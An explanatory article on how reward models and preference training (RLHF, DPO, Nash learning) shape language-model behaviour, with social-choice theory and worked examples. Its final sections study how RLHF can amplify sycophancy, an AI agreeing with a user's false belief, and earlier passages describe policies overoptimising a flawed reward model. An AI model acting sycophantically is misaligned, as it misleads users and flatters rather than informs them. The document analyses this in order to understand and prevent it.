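# How Reward Models and Preference Training Change Model Behaviour Through Comparison

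## How preference training works and what outputs are compared with

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements that one output is better than another. Developers apply it late in a model's production, after the model has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This stage shapes how the model answers people: its tone and format, how much it explains, and which requests it refuses. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a scoring model to people's preferences and then train the language model to produce outputs that it scores highly. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers now combine preference training with two other methods at this stage, imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result,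 such as mathematics.

Preference training was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for both from people's choices between video clips a second or two long. In some domains, people found it easier to compare two clips than to score one numerically, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to a wide range of instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Textbooks still teach InstructGPT's three-step recipe as the standard one.

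### One prompt through the pipeline

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the example of a student asking how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response apologises, gives a reason and promises a date. Another tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A language model assigns a probability to each of these responses, and to every other string of text, by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens (words or pieces of words). $\pi(y \mid x)$ denotes the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as this distribution over responses.

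Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person, or sometimes a stronger model, supplies a good answer to the prompt, and training makes that answer more probable by reducing the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting model answers the student instead of, for example, continuing the message with more questions.

The fine-tuned model then produces several responses to the same prompt, which differ because sampling is random. Suppose they include both the polite reply and the brusque one, and a labeler marks the polite one as better. The two replies then form a *preference pair*, which is a chosen response and a rejected response to one prompt. The responses can also come from different sources. Stiennon and colleagues drew theirs from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the Reddit posters'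 own summaries. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats choosing which pairs to label as a design problem, and proposes generating more responses than people can label, then picking the most informative pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses, and split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 to 36 per ranking. A response in the middle of a ranking is therefore the chosen one in some pairs and the rejected one in others. The labels are noisy, since the labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A language model can also do the labelling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this scales well but may pass on the labelling model's biases, and that a bare choice between two responses can hide how strong the preference was.

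Next comes the *reward model*, which turns these choices into scores. The usual construction, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it, takes a pretrained language model, removes the final layer that would have produced words, and puts in its place a layer that produces one number, $r(x, y)$. Developers fit that number to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

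$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

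$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

and training reduces it by raising the chosen response's score and lowering the rejected one's by the same amount. Take four ranked responses whose scores all start out equal. Each pair pushes its winner up by half a unit and its loser down by half a unit. The second-best response wins two pairs and loses one, so its net push is upward, and the third-best gets the mirror image. How good the third-best response is on its own makes no difference to that.

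Last comes policy optimisation. The policy writes new responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy that is usually the model after SFT. The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Its weight is $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means less change. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Their results supported the second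 reason. When they optimised hard against an early reward model, labelers judged the summaries better at first, then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production systems in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so the steps repeat. Developers can also use an existing reward model instead of training their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to score everything the policy writes. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but the reinforcement learning doesn't use that dataset's human labels. Any comparisons that shaped the final model at this stage are therefore the ones Skywork-Reward-V2's developers used to train it.

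### Scores without a zero

Suppose the reward model gives the polite reply a 2 and the brusque one a 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the polite reply. If the scores were 102 and 101 instead, the difference would still be 1, so the prediction would still be 0.73 and the loss on the pair would still be 0.31. A reward model that added 100 to every score would therefore fit the labels equally well, and no number of additional pairs could distinguish it from the original.

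The reward scale has no natural zero, so people who need one have to set it. Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and shift them to average zero. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero so that the human-written reference summaries average 0, and Ouyang and colleagues do the same with the labelers' demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues make the general point that the data do not determine a unique reward function unless someone fixes the reward of a reference action in advance.

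Subtracting a constant from every score changes neither the differences between scores nor the best policy, since it lowers the objective by the same amount for every policy. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss would not change if the reward model added 5 to the score of every answer about late assignments and nothing to the scores of answers about cookery. A single network produces all the scores, which probably keeps them from drifting apart at random, but nothing in the loss ties scores on different prompts together, so an answer that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

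### Reward models that judge in words

The reward model described so far is *scalar* (or discriminative), meaning that it takes one response and outputs one number. A *generative* reward model is a language model that takes the prompt and two responses and writes a verdict, A or B, often after some written reasoning. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds. The training loss for the generative kind is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the correct letter and doesn't use a score.

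Unlike scores, pairwise verdicts can depend on which response comes first in the prompt. The tests in *RightDiff* (2026), a method for training judges that compare responses, therefore present every pair in both orders and average the accuracy. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A scalar model can't produce a cycle because its scores are numbers, which have an order.

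Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each response, but a pairwise judgement only identifies the better of two responses. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual solution is to compare each sampled response with a reference response, which the current policy writes by taking its most probable token at every step. The reward is the probability that the judge picks the sample. They found that these probabilities become poorly calibrated when the judge reasons before answering. Their method instead counts each sample's wins, either against the other samples for the prompt or against a small set of fixed "anchor" responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, this raised the trained policy's result from 35.8% to 41.3%.

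### Two shorter routes

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. As N grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selection by the reward models did, and at a much lower quality.

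Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with each response's score replaced by $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable the policy makes that response than the reference model does.

### What a response is compared with

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's reinforcement learning as making higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Ratings can be higher or lower relative to four things, which enter the training pipeline at different points. The polite reply, with its score of 2, can illustrate all four.

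Each response is compared with the other response in its pair. The labeler makes this comparison when choosing between them, and the reward model is trained on the choice. DPO puts the comparison directly into the policy's loss. The polite reply would probably beat the brusque one, but it would win only 27% of the time against a reply that also drafts the email for the student and deserves a score of 3, so most labels from that second pairing would count against it.

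A *reference output* is a fixed response, or a response from a designated source, against which others are measured. It can serve as one member of a labelled pair, like the Reddit posters' summaries, as the zero point of the scores, or as the response that others are compared with during policy optimisation, like Wang and colleagues' anchors. In that last role, the reward a response earns depends on how it compares with the reference. If the reference comes from the current policy, it changes during training, so a response that was clearly better than the reference early in training may be worse than it later.

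*The other samples in a group.* During policy optimisation, many algorithms draw several responses per prompt and subtract a baseline from each reward. The result is the *advantage*. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the baseline is the group's average reward. Suppose the polite reply scores 2. If the other responses score 0, 1 and 1, the average is 1 and the polite reply becomes more likely. If they score 3, 3 and 4, the average is 3 and it becomes less likely. Best-of-N also compares responses to the same prompt, but it keeps only the highest-scoring one and changes no weights.

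Outputs are also compared with the *reference model*, a whole distribution, through the KL penalty or DPO's loss. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has made the polite reply ten times as probable as it was under the reference model. The penalty is $0.5 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.15$, which lowers the polite reply's score from 2 to 0.85. If the brusque reply's probability has not changed, it keeps its full score of 1. The polite reply then ranks below the brusque one on the penalised score, which training maximises, even though its score before the penalty is higher.

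### Copying and comparing

Supervised fine-tuning makes none of these comparisons. The loss on a demonstration depends only on the probability of that response, so training always pushes that probability up, whether the demonstrator gave the best possible answer or passed over a much better one. Other responses lose probability because probabilities sum to one, but the data never identify any particular response as worse. As a result, Stiennon and colleagues note, training does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms, and it teaches the model to reproduce poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

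In Lambert's account, imitation gives the model a specific response to learn, while preference training shows it what a better response looks like and what to avoid. Zeng and colleagues credit this, in part, with letting models find responses better than any in the demonstration data. A model fine-tuned on a mediocre answer will learn to produce it, but preference training gives no such guarantee. In a preference set, the same answer may be chosen or rejected, depending on the response it is paired with. Later in training, a score of 2 may raise or lower the answer's probability.

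## What theory says a comparison-trained score measures

A reward model's score could estimate how good a response is on a scale shared by all annotators, or it could summarize how often the response won against the others it was compared with. These interpretations are equivalent if annotators differ only by random noise. But if annotators disagree about what a good answer is, the score only summarizes wins, and the ranking of two responses can depend on comparisons with a third.

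### When annotators agree

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the conditions needed for a score to estimate quality. Every response must have a fixed true value. Each annotator must add a personal bias to that value and pick the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases must follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair. Given enough comparisons, the fitted scores then match the true values, apart from an arbitrary constant shared by all responses to a prompt. Standard preference data has no comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would tie these constants together, and Sun and colleagues argue for collecting them.

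Reward modelling also has very little data about each response, which typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models when Sun and colleagues described it, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. One comparison isn't enough to determine a response's score, so the network has to infer it from features the response shares with others. The score therefore depends mostly on how similar text fared in other comparisons.

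Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give an exact test for whether the Bradley-Terry model can fit a set of preferences. The odds have to multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, then A must beat C by four to one. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing responses independently, from two separate distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score is then

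$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

plus the usual constant. This case is realistic, because developers sometimes build synthetic pairs by having one generator write all the good responses and another write all the bad ones. A reward model trained on such pairs learns what distinguishes the two generators. If both are equally likely to write a given response, it scores zero on this scale, however good or bad it is.

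### When annotators disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, and any bias in the annotator's judgement, such as a liking for agreement. The reward model still has to give each response a single score, so it must combine judgements that conflict because of hidden context.

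Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it combines them by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda score of a response is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the pool of responses that supplies the comparisons, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $z$. Under the theorem's conditions, one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

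The proof is short. For a response $y$ in the pool, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to its score is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The first term is the average win rate that the scores predict for $y$, and the second is its average win rate in the data, which is its Borda score. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the two are equal for every response. Raising $r(y)$ always raises the predicted win rate, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality between predicted and observed win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

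The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random (uniformly, in the original version), a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. The last assumption is the furthest from practice, because one network produces all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a restricted reward model, such as one that is linear in fixed features, can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The proof constructs one such case but doesn't estimate how often they occur. The ranking also depends on the labels. If developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority verdict, the fitted scores rank responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

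### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how adding an option can reverse a Borda count ranking. Five people name their favourite colour. Between red and blue, two choose red and three choose blue, so blue gets the higher reward. When green is added, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red now has the higher Borda count, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

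| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red now has the highest score because it beats green five times out of five, while blue beats green only three times. A policy trained to maximise this reward will answer "red", although a majority prefers blue to either of the other colours.

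These preferences fail Pukdee and colleagues' test. Blue beats red by three to two and red always beats green, so blue should always beat green, but it doesn't. Pukdee and colleagues also proved that in such cases the fit finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With all three pairs equally common, the best-fitting scores put red about 0.3 above blue. These scores predict that red will beat blue 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The error on this pair allows a better fit on the two pairs that include green.

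The weighting makes the result depend on who or what wrote the responses. If developers draw both colours in each pair independently from a pool, red outscores blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. If the pool came from a language model that rarely outputs "green", the same five people would produce a reward model that ranks blue first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a Bradley-Terry reward model scores a response by implicitly comparing it with the distribution the model was trained on.

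Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked the reversal by simulation. They generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one person, and recording that person's choice. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and then trained a policy against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both started as copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The policy almost never answered red when there were two colours, but almost always did when there were three. The result cleanly confirms the theory, but in a very artificial setting with one prompt, three one-word answers and a very weak KL penalty. Small errors in the reward matter a great deal when the penalty is this weak, because the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, a reward 0.3 higher for red than for blue makes red about 400 times as probable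 if the two started equally probable.

Red may be a reasonable answer, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues find it counterintuitive because it overrides a majority. Two of the five people put blue last, and nobody puts red last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring responses with broad acceptability over those with strong but narrower support, which is a defence of the rule if the aim is a compromise. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. It is harder to defend the result's dependence on green, which nobody ranks first.

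Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the three people who like blue best falsely rank green above red, the scores become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, so blue wins.

### Irrelevant alternatives

Green violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the principle that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studies a version about how people choose from a menu, in which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu. The Bradley-Terry model, extended to menus of more than two options, assumes this. Human choices between texts don't fit this assumption, because texts can be near-synonyms.

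Their example is a model that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. If "feline" is added as an option as good as "cat", and the ratio between "dog" and "cat" has to stay at one to one, each option must get a third. Adding a synonym for "cat" has therefore cut the share for "dog" from a half to a third. Real people would still choose "dog" half the time, and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

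A reward model that assumes IIA produces misleading scores when votes split this way. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, and every menu has two responses of the popular kind and one of the less popular kind. Each popular response wins 30% of the time, and the less popular one wins 40%. The fitted model therefore gives the less popular response the highest score, $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$ above the other two.

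Xu and colleagues tested this on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who were instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. They chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, however many answers they were shown. When each of the 800 training queries had one answer from each model, the reward model almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher, and it predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%. The annotators' preferences were the same in both cases, but the three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

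This problem arises with menus of three or more responses. Xu and colleagues concede that it is "not pronounced" when annotators compare two at a time, which is the usual practice. They suggest converting choices from longer menus into pairs, but warn that this may have flaws of its own. Their own test would show such a flaw if the chosen answer simply counted as beating each of the others. The short GPT-3.5 answer would win three pairs whenever an annotator chose it and lose only one whenever an annotator didn't. Over many queries, it would win 0.9 pairs for every 0.7 it lost, so it would still come out ahead. Full rankings, like those Ouyang and colleagues collected, avoid this because an annotator who wants an informative answer ranks the short one below the other three.

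Comparing responses in pairs protects against vote-splitting within a query, but not against the colour reversal, which happened with pairs. In Xu and colleagues' setting, there are only two kinds of response, and people care only about the kind. The more popular kind therefore has the higher Borda score, regardless of the proportion of each kind in the pool. With three kinds, the ranking can depend on those proportions.

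### Near-duplicates

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space and the model changes as developers collect data. The number of "candidates" that express a given idea depends largely on chance in sampling, so a model may word one answer in ten ways and another in only two.

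Borda count is sensitive to which options are in the pool. Suppose red is ahead among the three colours, and we add three near-copies of blue, such as navy, azure and cobalt, that people rank just as they rank blue. Green is now one option in six, below the one-fifth share that keeps red ahead, so blue overtakes red. Adding three near-copies of red instead would also make blue win, because they too reduce the share of green, the colour that red reliably beats.

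Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward-model fitting is not robust to approximate clones and proposed a repair. An algorithm is robust in this sense if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes any score. Their method represents each response as a point in space and weights it by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In their illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two responses' weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

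They tried this on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the original data, the standard method gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, it gave descriptions about art the highest average. The weighted method's averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues built this case to show the problem, and say it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in real datasets. With the weighted method, developers no longer have to remove duplicates, but they do have to choose a good measure of how close responses are to each other. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to that measure.

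### Strength of preference

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider whether a chatbot that advises students on applying to college should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, losing 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 3.2 units per user, but responses that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to penalise them.

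If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the reward model ranks responses by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can do this in general from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same 50-50 labels as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe partial remedies, such as asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one, or recording how long people take to decide.

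Real data shows some evidence of hidden context. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on all of it isn't told which standard applied to each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a reward model that learns a spread of scores for each response, with disagreement producing a wider spread, and used the bottom of the spread as the reward. That cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

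### Optimising the preference directly

Munos and colleagues' answer to these problems is to give up the single score. They train a preference model that takes two responses and outputs the probability that a random person prefers the first. The policy then solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats a response from $\pi'$. This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In one version of the training, the current policy writes a response, an opponent that blends the current and initial policies writes another, and the reward is the first response's probability of winning.

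Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this method, *Nash learning*, aims at the same solution as a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which chooses a probability distribution over the options instead of a single winner. If one option beats every other head-to-head, it gets all the probability. In the colour example, blue beats every other colour whether or not green is included. In their simulation, a policy trained by a related self-play method answered blue almost every time in both cases. They also tried three people whose preferences form a cycle, so that each colour beats one of the others by two to one. The self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time. The PPO policy answered green every time, having settled on that colour by chance during training.

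*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the best average benefit that any policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit that the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and $s$ measures how reliably people pick the option that benefits them more. For large $s$, every method has a distortion of at least about $s/2$ if each person provides one comparison. Nash learning achieves that bound, however developers sample the pairs. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about $s$ when there is no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in $s$, and has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. These are worst-case results, and distortion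 on ordinary datasets may be much lower.

Nash learning takes more compute because it needs a second response to compare against, and it doesn't give developers a score for a single response on its own. It also protects only partly against clones. Exact copies don't change a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. Nash learning also doesn't recover how much people care. With only two options, it picks the majority's choice, as Borda count does, so a chatbot trained this way would still leave out the Pell Grant.

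## What theory says about when training makes a behaviour more common

The standard method trains the policy to maximise the single score minus a KL penalty. For any one prompt, this problem has an exact solution, which shows which behaviours become more or less common.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt, and suppose the policy can be any distribution over responses. The best one is

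$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

This is the multiplication by $e^{r/\beta}$ from the colour simulation, with the results divided by $Z$ so that they sum to one. To prove that this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

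Substituting this into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is $\beta \log Z$ and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof of the same result and traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s, well before language model researchers rediscovered it. DPO's loss comes from the equation for $r(y)$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* uses the last equation to measure a policy's shortfall from the best policy, which equals $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

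Dividing $\pi^*(y)$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ shows that a response becomes more likely than before exactly when

$$r(y) > \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The threshold on the right lies between the average and the highest reward of all the responses the reference model might give. When $\beta$ is large, the threshold is close to the average. As $\beta$ shrinks, it rises towards the highest reward, so fewer responses exceed it. Halpern and colleagues connect this result to Borda count. Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, the response whose probability grows by the largest factor is the one with the highest Borda score.

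Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and says they think it does. It doesn't, so a response that agrees is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. The reference model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Let $\beta$ be 1, and let every agreeing answer score 1.0.

| Score of correcting answers | Threshold | Agreement after training |
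|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 21% |

The reward for agreeing is the same in every row, but training makes agreement more or less common depending on how the reward model scores the corrections. A smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, agreement rises to 98% if corrections score 0.5 and falls to 0.3% if they score 1.5.

### The covariance theorem

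Real responses don't fall into two groups with one score each. Some agreeing answers score well and others badly, and so do some corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem that covers the general case. (They use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so their formulas look different.) Let $g(y)$ measure any behaviour, for example by being 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

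$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's responses. This follows from the formula for $\pi^*$, which gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\, e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$ leaves the covariance divided by $Z$.

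For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change in its probability is

$$\frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p_1$ is the reference model's probability of showing the behaviour, $p_0 = 1 - p_1$, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with and without it. For the first row of the table, the formula gives $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (2.72 - 1.65) / 1.97 \approx 0.11$, the rise from 30% to 41%.

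Optimisation is weak when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of rewards. The exponential is then nearly a straight line, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{p_1\, p_0}{\beta}\, \big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without the behaviour. Under weak optimisation, then, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, a rule that predicted the direction of change when Shapira and colleagues tried it with public reward models. In the muscle example the approximation gives a rise of 0.105, close to the exact 0.114.

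The overall change in a behaviour across a set of prompts is the average of the changes on each prompt, so sycophancy can increase overall while falling on many individual questions. As optimisation gets stronger, whether each further step makes the behaviour more or less common depends on the covariance between behaviour and reward under the current policy. This covariance may have a different sign from the covariance under the starting model.

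### Behaviours that are almost always or almost never present

The factor $p_1 p_0$ is 0.25 for a behaviour that the starting model shows half the time, but 0.0099 for one that it shows 1% or 99% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward advantage of 0.5, training raises a behaviour's frequency from 50% to 62%, from 1% to 1.6%, or from 99% to 99.4%. Shapira and colleagues infer that if a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes, training has almost nothing to amplify.

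That inference is safe only while optimisation is fairly weak. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, compare two responses $a$ and $b$ using the same optimum:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

A rare response overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by $\beta$, outweighs its lower starting probability. The change can look sudden as $\beta$ falls. Suppose a behaviour appears in one response in a thousand and scores 1 point more than every other response. Its frequency rises to only 0.3% at $\beta = 1$, but to 13% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. Small shifts can also matter if the behaviour is dangerous, because a move from 1% to 1.6% means about 60% more incidents.

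### Rare, very high rewards

When $\beta$ is small, averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ give far more weight to the highest rewards, so a few responses can determine whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while nearly all corrections score 0 and a few score very highly. For example, if 1% of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0, corrections average only 0.05. Weak optimisation therefore favours agreement, which rises from 30%, the same starting point as before, to 39% at $\beta = 2$. Agreement is 32% at $\beta = 1$ but only 1.4% at $\beta = 0.5$, because the high-scoring corrections have grown from 0.7% of the model's output to 98%.

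The reversal is welcome in this example, but it would be worrying if the labels were swapped. A reward model that scores corrections higher than agreeing answers on average can still make a policy more sycophantic if it gives a few agreeing answers very high scores. An audit that compares only average scores would miss this.

Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly, except that only the ranking of responses matters. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties for the top score, Shapira and colleagues show that selecting the best of $N$ changes the behaviour by exactly

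$$N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, then best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four samples are corrections, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%. This holds whether the gap in scores is 0.5 or 0.05. With a KL penalty and $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.05 would raise agreement only to 31%.

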